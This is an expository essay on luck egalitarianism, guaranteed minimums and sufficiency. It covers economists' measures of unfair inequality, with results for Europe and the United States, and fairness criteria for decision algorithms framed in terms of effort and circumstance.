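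A guaranteed minimum would relieve a carer's poverty, but it would give her only what it gives an idler. Counting care as work would be a better answer. Eyal (2007) suggests another answer in *Egalitarian Justice and Innocent Choice*. He argues that a disadvantage can be unjust even if it results from a perfectly free choice, and he revises luck egalitarianism to allow for this.

Even prudent people can end up in the driver's position. Anderson describes a family that has had so much bad luck that it can no longer afford both insurance and food. The family sensibly buys food. If an accident follows, a strict luck egalitarian would say that the family chose to be uninsured.

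### Having to prove a lack of talent

To apply the equity principle to individuals, officials must find out why each person is poor. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff (1998), in *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos*, considers someone who is out of work when jobs are plentiful. This person cannot blame a shortage of jobs, so to qualify for help they must convince officials that they lack the talent to get one. Wolff calls this a *shameful revelation*. It humiliates the people the equity principle is supposed to help, and he thinks it gives even an ideal egalitarian society a reason to prefer unconditional benefits.

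Anderson makes a similar complaint. She imagines a "State Equality Board" sending cheques with letters that tell recipients their talents are too meagre to be worth much to anyone. She adds that claimants would have an incentive to present themselves as helpless. Officials would also have to make intrusive judgements, such as whether a soldier who began smoking in combat should have resisted.

Firth (2013), in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*, replies to Wolff that people feel shame only if they believe they lack something that gives a person value. In an ideal egalitarian society nobody would think that a person's value depends on marketable talent, so nobody would be ashamed to lack it. This is a good answer to Wolff's claim about an ideal society, but it helps little in societies where many people judge themselves by what they earn. Firth reports that Wolff later explored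 gentler tests, such as sensitive interviews combined with counselling.

Roemer's method avoids some of the humiliation because it compares whole groups. A government could adjust taxes and school budgets using data on income and parentage, without asking anyone to plead their case. This would be harder with talent, which the government would have to test.

The worry about shame also counts against many guaranteed minimums. If a state pays a minimum income only to people who cannot work, as Rawls's later view would allow, someone has to check that recipients cannot work. Only a benefit that everyone receives, such as Van Parijs's basic income, avoids such tests.

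### Three grounds for a floor

The simplest reason for a floor is that some people do not have enough. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that it matters morally whether each person has enough, not whether some have more than others. Philosophers call this view *sufficientarianism*. Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003) bases a version of it on the compassion an impartial spectator would feel. Only people below the level at which compassion begins have priority, and their priority is absolute.

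Crisp illustrates the upper limit with a choice between two gifts of fine wine in an imaginary Beverly Hills. Ten rich people each have a wellbeing of 80, and 10,000 super-rich people each have 90. One gift would raise each of the rich to 82, a total gain of 20. The other would raise each of the super-rich to 92, a total gain of 20,000. Crisp finds it absurd to claim that justice requires giving the wine to the rich because they have less.

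On this ground, the floor should be set where people have enough, which may be well above destitution. For Frankfurt, people have enough money when they are content, or have good reason to be content, with no more than they have. Crisp sets the floor at the point where the spectator's compassion ends.

However, a concern for sufficiency does not automatically protect people who are responsible for their own poverty. In *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, a reply to the philosopher Larry Temkin, Crisp (2003) allows that responsibility for one's plight may weaken or remove a claim to help. The spectator might then feel less compassion for Bert, or none. Anyone who wants a floor "irrespective of circumstance or effort" must add that need creates a claim whatever its cause.

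Anderson bases her guaranteed minimum on citizens' equal standing. In her view, the aim of equality is to end oppression, and compensating people for bad luck distracts from that. Citizens owe one another whatever each needs to function as a human being, as a worker and as an equal member of a democracy. This includes food, shelter, medical care, education, and clothes a person can wear in public without shame.

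The level therefore depends on the society. Anderson says that equal standing in the United States requires literacy in English but no other language, while in some countries it might require literacy in several. Everyone must have access to food that their society considers dignified, which excludes pet food, but nobody is owed a gourmet diet. Once everyone can live as an equal, she finds further inequality of income much less troubling. She thinks Rawls's difference principle is too demanding, because it could require large sacrifices from people just above the bottom for very small gains to those below them.

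Albertsen and Nielsen discuss an objection by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who imagines a republic whose citizens stand in equal relations to one another but all live in equally harsh conditions. Anderson can partly answer this with her list of what a human being needs, but that part of her guaranteed minimum seems to rest more on need than on equality.

Her guarantee is also unconditional for medical care but not for income, a distinction that CCC's wording does not make. She would provide treatment to the negligent driver and the smoker with lung cancer, however responsible they are for their condition, although she would not compensate the smoker for lost enjoyment of life. But she lets a society make income depend on work for people who can work and can find a job.

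A more modest argument for a guaranteed minimum is that nobody can reliably tell effort from circumstance. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help, 800 of them destitute because of their circumstances and 200 because of their own choices. Officials help those they judge blameless and turn the others away, and they are equally accurate with both groups.

| Accuracy of the officials | Blameless people turned away | Responsible people turned away | Total turned away | Total for each blameless person |
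|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 180 | 260 | 3.25 |
| 99% | 8 | 198 | 206 | 25.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 200 | – |

A floor would pay something to everyone the officials turn away. With 90 per cent accuracy, getting 1 unit of money to a blameless person costs 3.25 units. Even someone who sees no value in helping the others should support the payment as long as 1 unit does more good for a blameless destitute person than 3.25 units do for taxpayers. Each further unit does the recipient less good than the one before, so the floor should stop rising when the two benefits are equal. With 99 per cent accuracy, the floor should be much lower, because 1 unit must do more good for a blameless person than 25.75 units do for taxpayers.

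The argument from error supports a guaranteed minimum only when we can't perfectly separate effort from circumstance. It is therefore compatible with the judgment that inequalities due to effort are fair. But it is a strong reason to apply the equity principle cautiously, because Roemer's method attributes all unexplained variation to effort.

### Replies from luck egalitarians

Many luck egalitarians reply that justice is not the only thing that matters. Cohen was a pluralist of this kind, and Shlomi Segall adds a separate duty to meet basic needs in *Health, Luck, and Justice* (2010). They can say that society should pay for Bert's operation even though his plight is not unjust. They would then accept that the equity principle is an incomplete guide to policy but deny that it is a false account of fairness.

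Albertsen and Nielsen think the reply answers the complaint about terrible results but not the charge of inconsistency. Luck egalitarians, like other egalitarians, believe that the state must treat every citizen with equal concern and respect. If abandoning Bert fails to do this, luck egalitarians contradict their own basic principle when they deny that it is unjust, and appealing to charity does not remove the contradiction.

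Luck egalitarians could answer that the state shows Bert equal concern by giving him the same opportunities as everyone else and then respecting his choices. Albertsen and Nielsen note that luck egalitarians rarely argue for this. As Albertsen and Nielsen interpret Anderson, a rule is respectful if a reasonable, self-respecting person could accept it even when it goes against them. By that test, it seems disrespectful to let someone die when an operation is available. Refusing an income to someone who has turned down a suitable job is harder to condemn, because a self-respecting person might well accept that rule. Equal respect is therefore a better basis for emergency care than for an unconditional income.

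Other luck egalitarians would make people insure themselves. According to Anderson, Arneson argues that foresight and strength of will depend partly on genes and upbringing. He concludes that society should protect the imprudent from their own choices, for example with compulsory pension contributions. Anderson objects that society would then be telling citizens they are too stupid to run their lives. She instead justifies compulsory contributions on the ground that everyone has a duty to help others in an emergency and so must help to pay.

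*In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* mentions the separate problem that rescuing negligent people as cases arise would invite free-riding. This supports compulsory insurance without implying that anyone is stupid, since people who will receive help anyway should pay for it in advance. But this argument assumes that society will rescue them, which is the point in dispute.

Insurance can also separate a person's choice from their luck. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, argues that people should never be held responsible for being lucky or unlucky. Suppose 1,000 riders go without helmets, each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious crash, and an operation costs $50,000. About ten will crash, and charging each of the 1,000 riders $500 covers the $500,000 for their operations. Bert then pays for the risk he chose, and so do the riders who did not crash. Anderson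 supports a cigarette tax for a similar reason.

Insurance is a convincing answer in Bert's case, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum. If one in six roulette players needed treatment costing $300,000, each player would owe $50,000, which might ruin them. Insurance also doesn't help the idlers in the four-person example, because they didn't gamble and lose. They got the 40 they could expect from idling.

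A more promising reply is that the equity principle does not fix how much people should lose by their choices. Albertsen and Nielsen describe Serena Olsaretti's argument that luck egalitarians need a *principle of stakes*, which determines what people should lose by the choices they are responsible for. In an example by Zofia Stemplowska, an employer could dismiss people who arrive late, dock their pay or make them work twice the minutes they missed. All three penalize people for something they are responsible for, but they differ greatly in severity.

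A floor can limit the stakes. The floor of 50 in the four-person example reduced the reward for hard work without removing it, which CCC's version of the principle allows. But the reason for choosing 50 must come from need, equal standing or some other value, so the principle is still incomplete. The stronger version, in which effort must earn its full reward, does not allow such a limit, so it is false if the third step of the argument is right.

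The last reply is that real choice is rarer than it looks. Anderson describes how Roemer would apply his ranks to smokers with lung cancer. Two smokers who have each smoked for the median number of years for their own type should receive equal help with the costs, even if one smoked for 8 years and the other for 25. This approach treats much apparent recklessness as circumstance, so fewer people lose their claim to help.

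But ranks are relative, so every type has a bottom rank, however hard its members try. Both idlers in the four-person example are at the lower rank of their type, so this reply does not help them. Listing more circumstances reduces the problem by dividing the population into smaller types. If the listed circumstances explained all differences in income, none would be due to effort. The principle would then give all four people 60, which would remove the objection but also leave no differences in effort to reward.

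### Where to draw the line

A guaranteed minimum also faces two main objections, which Dumitru (2020) identifies in *Rescuing sufficientarianism from itself*: that the threshold is arbitrary and that sufficientarians disregard inequality above it.

The choice of threshold matters most if people below it have absolute priority. With a threshold of 50, a gain of 1 for someone at 49 would come before a gain of 30 for someone at 51, or for each of a thousand such people. Carl Knight, a philosopher at Glasgow, argues that absolute priority gives too little weight to the size of benefits and the number of people who receive them. He also thinks an unconditional guarantee neglects responsibility, and he would balance sufficiency against other considerations.

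Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, describes the doctrine more moderately, as giving people below the threshold at least some priority. This softens the jump at 50 but doesn't explain why the threshold is there. One way to justify a threshold is to look for goods that everybody needs, but Davies (2023), in *What Do 'Humans' Need?*, finds difficulties with this approach too.

Segall, in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, goes further and argues that no fundamental value explains why bringing someone up to a threshold should in itself make an outcome better. His objection concerns the value of outcomes, so it need not rule out a duty to meet basic needs. Such a duty doesn't need an exact natural boundary either. Countries set a voting age although nothing special happens to people on that birthday. The exact level of a guaranteed minimum may also be a convention, as long as there are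 good reasons for choosing a figure in that range.

Scarcity is a harder problem. If ten people each need 20 units of food to survive and there are only 100 units, everyone would die if the food were shared equally, but five would survive if they each got 20 units. In *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory* (2025), Cato and Chung formally analysed lifeboat cases in response to recent defences of sufficientarianism by Davies and Lasse Nielsen. They also examined *continuity*, roughly the requirement that a tiny change in someone's wellbeing should not abruptly change how we rank outcomes.

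Responsibility may matter when there is too little for everyone. Suppose a hospital can treat either the reckless driver or the pedestrian he hit. Many people who would never abandon the driver would still treat the pedestrian first. Davies and Savulescu (2020) defend a rule of this kind in *From sufficient health to sufficient responsibility*. They let responsibility count against a patient, even one in very poor health, if ignoring it would leave someone who is not responsible below the threshold. The patient must have had enough control over their conduct and have failed to respond to good reasons for acting differently when they could have done so. On this view, the driver keeps his claim to treatment but may have to wait.

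The objection about inequality above the minimum comes mainly from Paula Casal's "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007). Casal separates the positive claim that it matters that people have enough from the negative claim that no other distributive principle matters once they do. Someone who accepts both claims has no grounds to object if everyone has enough but employers still pay women less than men for the same work. The argument for a guaranteed minimum needs only the positive claim, so its supporters can still apply the equity principle to inequalities above the minimum.

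## How each objection changes the measurement of unfair inequality

A government that wanted to guarantee a minimum and apply the equity principle above it would need to know how much of its country's inequality is unfair. Economists estimate this by comparing people's actual incomes with the incomes they would have under a fair distribution. Each objection changes which distribution counts as fair, so it can change the estimate a lot even if nobody's income changes.

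### Replacing incomes with type means

*The roots of inequality* (Brunori, Hufe and Mahler, 2023) describes the most widely used method. Researchers sort people into types, replace each person's income with the mean income of their type, and calculate how unequal the new figures are. Using the mean removes all inequality within types, which researchers using this method attribute to effort. The remaining inequality is associated with circumstances.

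A common index for the last step is the *mean log deviation*. If N people have incomes y₁ to y_N and the mean income is μ, it is:

MLD = (1/N) Σ ln(μ / yᵢ)

The index is 0 when all incomes are equal, and it is especially sensitive to very low incomes. In the four-person example, incomes before redistribution were 100, 60, 60 and 20, with a mean of 60. The talented hard worker contributes ln(60/100) = −0.511, the two people with 60 contribute 0 each, and the untalented idler contributes ln(60/20) = 1.099. Total inequality is the average of these four contributions, 0.147.

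The talented pair have a mean income of 80 and the untalented pair 40. Replacing each income with the mean for its type gives 80, 80, 40 and 40, for which the index is 0.059. By this method, 40 per cent of the inequality in the example is unfair. The remaining 0.088 is inequality within types.

Roemer's definition of equal opportunity gives a different answer because it compares people at the same rank. It attributes to effort only the difference between the hard workers' average of 80 and the idlers' average of 40. That difference accounts for 0.059 of the total, so the remaining 0.088, or 60 per cent, is unfair. Both methods treat talent as the only circumstance and use the same index. They disagree because the other method averages within types first, and the averages don't reflect how large a gap of 40 is for someone who has only 20.

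### Taking talent off the list

If a society accepts Nozick's claim that people are entitled to what their talents bring, and stops counting talent as a circumstance, all four people belong to a single type with a mean income of 60. Replacing each person's income with that mean leaves no inequality, so the unfair share falls from 40 per cent to zero.

Real data are harder to adjust because talent is correlated with other circumstances. Suppose that talented people earn 80 and untalented people 40, whoever their parents are, and that half the population has rich parents. Three-quarters of the rich parents' children are talented, but only a quarter of the poor parents' children are. The rich parents' children therefore earn 70 on average, and the poor parents' children 50. A researcher who left talent off the list of circumstances but kept parental income would report unfair inequality of 0.014,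 although parents affect income only through talent in this example. To respect Nozick's objection, the researcher would have to measure talent and remove its effects from the gap between the two groups.

Few countries have the data for this, but Roemer notes that Sweden's registers allow researchers to form over a thousand types. For Swedish men born between 1955 and 1967, the circumstances include parental income and education, family structure, and body mass index and IQ measured before adulthood. The outcome is long-run income, which is less affected by temporary luck than a single year's income. The circumstances account for about a third of the inequality in these men's long-run incomes, and IQ and parental income are both important. Most of the inequality is attributed to effort.

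Anyone who thinks the men are entitled to what their intelligence earns them would put the unfair share below a third. Deleting IQ from the list would probably lower the estimate by less than IQ's full contribution, because part of that contribution would be attributed to parental income, as in the example above.

IQ is also an imperfect measure of natural endowment, because upbringing and schooling affect it. The influence of upbringing and schooling makes no difference to Roemer, who argues that children below an *age of consent*, perhaps 16, are responsible for neither their nature nor their nurture. He therefore counts everything that happened to a child before that age, and everything the child did, as a circumstance. But it matters for the objection in CCC's footnote, which concerns only the "genetic lottery". Someone who accepts that objection could let people keep the gains from their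 genes but still object to the gains from a better school.

Genetic data could help to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Researchers can combine many small statistical associations between DNA variants and an outcome, such as years of schooling, into a single score that is fixed at conception. But children usually grow up with the parents who gave them their genes, so the score is correlated with upbringing. Comparing siblings reduces this problem because chance determines which of their parents' genes each child receives. A supporter of the equity principle would count the score as a circumstance, which would tend to raise the estimate of unfair inequality, whereas a follower of Nozick would use it to estimate how much inequality should be left uncorrected.

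A statistical association with biology doesn't establish what people are responsible for. Roemer once opposed a collaborator's proposal to treat brain scans as circumstances. He believes that every action has a corresponding brain state, whether or not the person is responsible for the action, so a scan can excuse someone only if it comes with a causal theory of the action. Genes are a better candidate because they come before any choice, and Roemer lists genetic characteristics among the natural circumstances. But researchers would still have to explain how a gene affects income. If it does so through other people's prejudice about skin colour, for example, a follower of Nozick might want to treat it differently from a gene that makes someone good at mathematics.

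### Adding a floor to the measure

The guaranteed minimum has the opposite effect, because it makes some inequality within types count as unfair. In *Measuring Unfair Inequality*, Hufe, Kanbur and Peichl (2018) combine equality of opportunity with freedom from poverty and give the two equal standing. They reject measures that use poverty only to adjust the value of each type's opportunities. If two types had equal mean incomes and half of each type were poor, such a measure would show no unfairness.

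A fair distribution in their sense must meet two main requirements:

1. Every type has the same mean income.
2. Everyone who was below the poverty line is brought exactly up to it, whatever the cause of their poverty.

Total income must also stay the same, and nobody above the line may be pushed below it. Many distributions could satisfy these conditions, so Hufe and colleagues also require the amounts above the line to keep their original proportions among people of the same type who start above it. Only one distribution then remains, and they construct it in two steps.

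With a floor of 50, the untalented idler needs another 30. The other three have 50, 10 and 10 above the floor, a total of 70. The first step takes three-sevenths of each of these amounts to provide the 30, leaving the four with 78.6, 55.7, 55.7 and 50.

The talented pair still average 67.1 and the untalented pair 52.9, so the second step moves money from the talented pair to the untalented pair. It must leave the untalented idler at the floor of 50. The talented pair together give up 14.3, in proportion to what each has above the floor, and the untalented hard worker receives all of it. The talented hard worker ends up with 66.7, the talented idler with 53.3, the untalented hard worker with 70 and the untalented idler with 50, so both types now average 60.

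For anyone who starts above the floor, the two steps amount to one formula, in which f is the floor, y is actual income and r is fair income:

r = f + (y − f)(1 − a)(1 − b)

Here a is the rate that pays for the floor, 3/7 in the example, and b is the rate that equalises the types. The rate b is 5/12 for the talented pair and −2.5 for the untalented hard worker. It is negative for her because she receives money.

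This distribution differs slightly from the 70, 50, 70 and 50 that resulted from adding a floor to Roemer's version of the principle. The untalented hard worker gets more than the talented one, although they have the same rank. Equalising the average incomes of the two types does not equalise incomes at each rank, and here the untalented hard worker receives all the money owed to her type. Someone who thinks equal effort should bring equal income would not call this distribution fair.

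To measure how far actual incomes are from fair ones, Hufe and colleagues use a generalisation of the mean log deviation:

D = (1/N) Σ [ln(rᵢ / yᵢ) + yᵢ / rᵢ − 1]

Each person contributes 0 to D if they have their fair income and a positive amount if they have more or less. A shortfall adds more than an excess of the same size. If the fair income is 60, a person with 30 contributes 0.193 and a person with 90 contributes 0.095. If the fair distribution gives everyone the mean, D equals the mean log deviation.

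The table applies the formula to the four-person example. It lists the fair incomes in the same order as before: talented hard worker, talented idler, untalented hard worker, untalented idler.

| What is unfair | Fair incomes | Unfair inequality | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between the talented and untalented averages | 75, 45, 90, 30 | 0.059 | 40% |
| Incomes below 50 | 78.6, 55.7, 55.7, 50 | 0.088 | 60% |
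| Both | 66.7, 53.3, 70, 50 | 0.107 | 73% |

Adding the floor raises the unfair share from 40 to 73 per cent. The separate figures add up to more than 0.107 because the two concerns overlap. The untalented idler is poor and also belongs to the disadvantaged type, so helping her reduces both kinds of unfairness. If we accept both objections, people are entitled to the gains from talent but nobody may fall below 50, and the unfair share is 60 per cent (second row).

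The level of the floor strongly affects the result. A floor of 40 lowers the combined figure from 0.107 to 0.080, which is 55 per cent of the total. Hufe and colleagues accept that the choice of poverty line is a moral assumption and that it strongly affects their estimates.

The formula could even express Nozick's theory if someone knew the history of every holding. In the earlier case of stolen property, the just incomes were 80, 60, 60 and 40. Unfair inequality measured against these incomes is 0.055, or 37 per cent of total inequality. It would be zero if all the incomes had come from just transfers. No survey of incomes and family background can distinguish these two cases, so economists cannot use such data alone to estimate inequality that is unfair in Nozick's sense.

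### Results for Europe and the United States

Hufe and colleagues applied the combined measure to 31 European countries in 2010 and to the United States from 1969 to 2012. They used household income after taxes and benefits, adjusted for household size, for people aged 25 to 59. They set the poverty line at 60 per cent of each country's median income. This line rises with the median, so it suits a guaranteed minimum based on equal standing better than one based on bare survival.

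The estimates group people into up to 36 types based on four circumstances: sex, the education of the better-educated parent, the occupation of the parent with the higher-status job, and whether the person was an immigrant. For the United States, race replaces immigration. Talent is not one of the circumstances, so its effects count as unfair only to the extent that talent is associated with one of the four, for example because educated parents tend to have children who do well at school. Nozick's defence of natural endowments therefore changes these figures much less than it changes the four-person example, where talent was the only circumstance.

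In Europe, unfair inequality averaged 0.029, or 17.6 per cent of all income inequality. Unequal opportunity alone accounted for 0.014, so adding the floor roughly doubled the estimate. The increase varied greatly between countries. Lithuania's inequality of opportunity was slightly below the European average, but the floor added 0.053, giving it the highest combined figure of the 31 countries, 0.066.

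The Netherlands had the lowest figure, 0.007. Finland and Norway both had 0.011, but this was 9.3 per cent of total inequality in Finland and 12.5 per cent in Norway, because Norwegian incomes were more equal overall. A country can look less fair in percentage terms just because it has less acceptable inequality, so Hufe and colleagues avoid using percentages to compare countries.

In the United States, unfair inequality rose from 0.023 in 1969 to 0.130 in 2012, about twice Lithuania's figure for 2010. Its share of total inequality rose from 16.6 to 32.6 per cent. Unfair inequality made up 39 per cent of the increase in total inequality between 1980 and 1995, and 52 per cent after 1995. Unequal opportunity and poverty contributed about equally to the trend.

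In the published version, also called *Measuring Unfair Inequality*, Hufe, Kanbur and Peichl (2022) extended the American data to 2014 and found that unfair inequality had kept pace with the growth of total inequality since 1980. They attributed the trend to falling social mobility, as parents' education and occupation came to matter more for their children's incomes. The finding that the United States was among the most unfair of the 32 countries in 2010 still held and seems fairly secure. But the two versions differ on when American inequality became less fair and on whether poverty was an equal cause.

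Mobility between generations is normally measured with a single circumstance, such as parental income, but equality of opportunity can involve many. *The relationship between intergenerational mobility and equality of opportunity* (2025) compares measures of the two across geographical areas to test whether low mobility, or a strong similarity between siblings, implies unequal opportunity.

### Missing circumstances and too many types

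Unrecorded circumstances make estimates of unequal opportunity too low. Hufe and colleagues suggest that their combined measure reduces this problem because it does not rely on circumstances alone. It does so for poor people, whose shortfall counts as unfair whatever caused it. But it still misses the loss to someone who earns 60, above a floor of 50, and would have earned 90 without an unrecorded childhood illness.

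Adding more circumstances can make the estimate too high. Suppose researchers sort 1,000 people at random into 100 groups of ten. The groups' average incomes will differ by chance, and these differences will account for about 10 per cent of the variance in income. If every person had a type of their own, all inequality would appear to be due to circumstances. The number of types also grows quickly as circumstances are added. Brunori and colleagues point out that ten circumstances with three possible values each produce 59,049 types, which is more than the number of people in most surveys.

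Many researchers avoid this by using a regression that gives each circumstance a separate effect on the logarithm of income. This method requires data on far fewer people, but it misses the effects of combinations of circumstances. For example, a poor childhood affects boys and girls differently, and a regression with one effect for sex and another for poverty cannot represent that difference. The resulting estimate is again too low.

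Brunori and colleagues instead let an algorithm choose the types, using a machine learning method called a *regression tree*. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It tests whether each circumstance is associated with income.
2. It picks the circumstance with the strongest evidence of an association, and stops if that evidence is too weak.
3. It divides people into two groups at the value of that circumstance where their incomes differ most clearly.
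4. It repeats the process within each group until no further split passes the test.

The final groups are the types. Testing many circumstances makes chance findings more likely, so the algorithm adjusts for the number of tests. With ten circumstances, it treats a result that would occur by chance 0.2 per cent of the time as a 2 per cent result. This is above the 1 per cent threshold that Brunori and colleagues use for their trees, so the algorithm would not make the split.

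A single tree can change considerably if a few people enter or leave the sample, so the researchers also build a *forest* of 200 trees. Each tree uses about 60 per cent of the people, chosen at random, and each split can use only a random selection of circumstances. The forest predicts a person's income by averaging the trees' predictions. To compare methods, the researchers fitted each one to two-thirds of the people in a country and checked how well it predicted the incomes of the remaining third. A method predicts badly if it has too few types, because it misses real differences, or too many, because it fits chance differences.

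Using data on the same 31 European countries, Brunori and colleagues found that some standard methods overestimated unequal opportunity in the Nordic countries and underestimated it in Germany and France, which made the two groups look more alike than they were. The forests reduced both errors, but they could not make up for missing data, and large errors could remain in small samples.

Trees also cannot show whether talent or family background caused a difference in income. If two circumstances are closely correlated, a tree may split on one and never use the other. A tree that split on parental income but not on IQ would not show that IQ was unimportant. Forests use more of the available circumstances, but they are built to predict incomes, and they can predict well without identifying which of two correlated factors caused the outcome. In any case, the European data contain no measure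 of ability. They cover circumstances such as the parents' education and jobs, whether both parents lived at home, and whether the family owned its house.

Another approach is to calculate an upper bound as well as a lower one. *Inequality of Opportunity in Education, Occupation, Income, and Wealth* (Kuikka and Thaning, 2024) does this for Sweden by combining machine learning with models that follow individuals and compare siblings. A model that follows people over several years can estimate the part of each person's income that stays constant. This part includes the effects of all lasting circumstances, recorded or not, and of lasting habits such as working hard, so counting all of it as unfair gives too high a figure. A follower of Nozick would think the figure overstates unfair inequality even more, because it also includes everything people earn from lasting talents.

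## Fairness criteria for algorithms that rest on circumstance and effort

Economists who measure unfair inequality study the incomes a whole population has already earned, but a bank, court or employer that uses an algorithm has to decide about individuals, usually before anyone knows the outcome. Computer scientists judge such algorithms by *fairness criteria*, which are testable conditions on their decisions or errors. Most of these criteria compare groups, such as women and men. They rarely mention circumstances or effort, but anyone choosing between them has to decide which differences between the groups people should be held responsible for.

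### The main criteria

In the formulas below, G is a person's group. Y is the true outcome, which is 1 if the person would succeed (for example, by repaying a loan or finishing a course) and 0 if not. Ŷ is the algorithm's decision, which is 1 if it selects the person and 0 if it rejects them. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) is the share of group a that the algorithm selects.

- *Equal selection rates*, also called demographic or statistical parity: the algorithm selects the same share of each group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b).
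- *Equal true positive rates*: among people who would succeed, it selects the same share of each group. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b).
- *Equalized odds*: true positive rates are equal, and so are false positive rates, the shares selected among people who would fail. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.
- *Equal predictive value*: among people with the same verdict, the same share of each group would succeed. P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, G = b), for ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1.
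- *Equal accuracy*: the algorithm is right about the same share of each group. P(Ŷ = Y | G = a) = P(Ŷ = Y | G = b).

Machine learning researchers call equal true positive rates "equal opportunity". The name is confusing, because the criterion takes as given who would succeed, whereas Roemer's principle concerns how people became able to succeed. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, also list a conditional version of equal selection rates. It compares only people who share certain other characteristics, such as education, which they interpret as ones people are responsible for.

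Another kind of criterion compares individuals. In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that an algorithm should treat similar people similarly. If p(x) is the chance of selection for a person with features x, and d(x, x′) is the distance between two people for the purpose at hand, the criterion is |p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′). What it requires depends on how distance is defined. Suppose two applicants have the same mathematics score but one went to a far worse school. They are alike if distance is the difference in their scores, but not if it is the difference in how far each outscored their classmates. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as circumstance before the criterion can be applied.

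Deleting the circumstance from the data is the simplest approach, but it often fails. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) describes the American "Ban the Box" campaign, which sought to stop employers from asking about criminal records in initial screening. Field studies found that employers without this information used race to guess who had a record, which hurt young black men without one and helped white applicants with one.

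### Sixty training places

A public employment office has 60 places on a training course and 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 60 applicants would complete the course, and in group B, 30 would. The office can predict perfectly who would complete it, so it can fill every place without admitting anyone who would drop out, but it must reject 30 of the 90 suitable applicants. In the table, a right decision means admitting an applicant who would complete the course or rejecting one who would not.

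| Criterion | Places for A | Places for B | What is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 30 | 30 | 30% of applicants get a place |
| Equal true positive rates | 40 | 20 | Two-thirds of suitable applicants get a place |
| Equal accuracy | 45 | 15 | 85% of applicants get the right decision |
| Equal predictive value (nearest whole numbers) | 49 | 11 | Everyone admitted would complete the course, as would 21–22% of those rejected |

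Equalized odds also gives 40 and 20, since the office admits no unsuitable applicants from either group.

A lottery among the 90 suitable applicants would admit, on average, 40 from group A and 20 from group B. This is fair if readiness for the course depends on effort, because every applicant who has prepared has the same chance. If the gap in readiness comes from circumstances, such as worse schools in group B's neighbourhoods, admitting 30 from each group is fairer. Under Roemer's method, the office would rank applicants within their own group and admit the top 30 from each.

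Either choice gives one group a reason to complain. If each group gets 30 places, a suitable applicant from group B is certain of a place, while an equally suitable applicant from group A has a 50% chance. If group A gets 40 places and group B gets 20, group B is disadvantaged again by the schools that held it back.

The gap may also have mixed causes. Suppose 45 members of group B would have been ready if they had grown up in group A's circumstances, so that circumstance explains half the gap. Dividing the places in a 60 to 45 ratio would give about 34 and 26, a split that none of the criteria in the table would produce.

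Equal selection rates waste no places in this example because group B happens to have exactly 30 suitable applicants. If there were 80 places, the criterion would require 40 people from each group. Ten people from group B would then drop out, while the office turned away 20 suitable applicants from group A. An office that wanted to correct for bad schooling might do better to run a preparatory course.

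### Deriving the criteria from a definition of effort

In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) show that several of these criteria follow from one definition of equal opportunity, depending on what counts as effort. Let d be what a person should get given their effort, and a be what they actually get. The difference, u = a − d, is the advantage or disadvantage the algorithm gives them. Opportunity is equal when, among people with the same d, the distribution of u is the same in every group.

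To derive equalized odds, Heidari and colleagues set a = Ŷ and d = Y, so that people should get the verdict that matches their true outcome:

1. Among people who would succeed, d is 1. Their advantage is 0 if the algorithm selects them and −1 if it rejects them.
2. The distribution of advantage is therefore the same in both groups only if the algorithm selects the same share of each, which means equal true positive rates.
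3. Among people who would fail, d is 0. Their advantage is 1 if the algorithm selects them and 0 if it does not, so false positive rates must be equal too.

If d is instead the same for everyone, there is only one level of effort, so the comparison covers the whole of each group and the criterion becomes equal selection rates. The other criteria need different choices of a and d.

| Criterion | What a person should get (d) | What a person gets (a) |
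|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | True outcome, Y | Verdict, Ŷ |
| Equal selection rates | The same for everyone | Verdict, Ŷ |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | 1 if the verdict is wrong, 0 if right |
| Equal predictive value | Verdict, Ŷ | True outcome, Y |

The employment office faces the same choice. If it holds applicants accountable for whether they would complete the course, d = Y and the split is 40 and 20. If it regards the whole difference between the groups as circumstance, d is the same for everyone and the split is 30 and 30.

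The derivation shows what someone must believe to use each criterion. Equalized odds assumes that everyone with the same true outcome is equally accountable for it, but Heidari and colleagues warn that past injustice may have shaped those outcomes. They object to equal accuracy because it doesn't distinguish errors that help people from errors that harm them. In the training case, equal accuracy means turning away 15 suitable applicants from each group, which is a quarter of group A's suitable applicants but half of group B's.

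The derivation of equal predictive value is harder to accept because it treats a prediction as a measure of effort. Heidari and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the law punishes equally drunk drivers alike, whether or not they crash, because crashing is largely luck. That seems right because the drivers chose to drink, but treating a prediction as a measure of effort is less convincing when it depends on things nobody chose.

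This criterion also relies on Roemer's ranks, but it counts everyone with a favourable verdict as one rank and everyone else as another. This loses much of the point of ranking people within their type. With 49 places for group A and 11 for group B, the top 49 per cent of group A get a favourable verdict but only the top 11 per cent of group B do. An applicant at the 80th centile of group A gets in and one at the 80th centile of group B does not, although Roemer would say they had made the same effort.

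Heidari and colleagues leave it to experts and the people affected to draw the line between effort and circumstance. An office can use their work to see what it commits to by adopting a criterion, but not to determine whether group B is responsible for its lower readiness.

### Why an algorithm cannot satisfy every criterion

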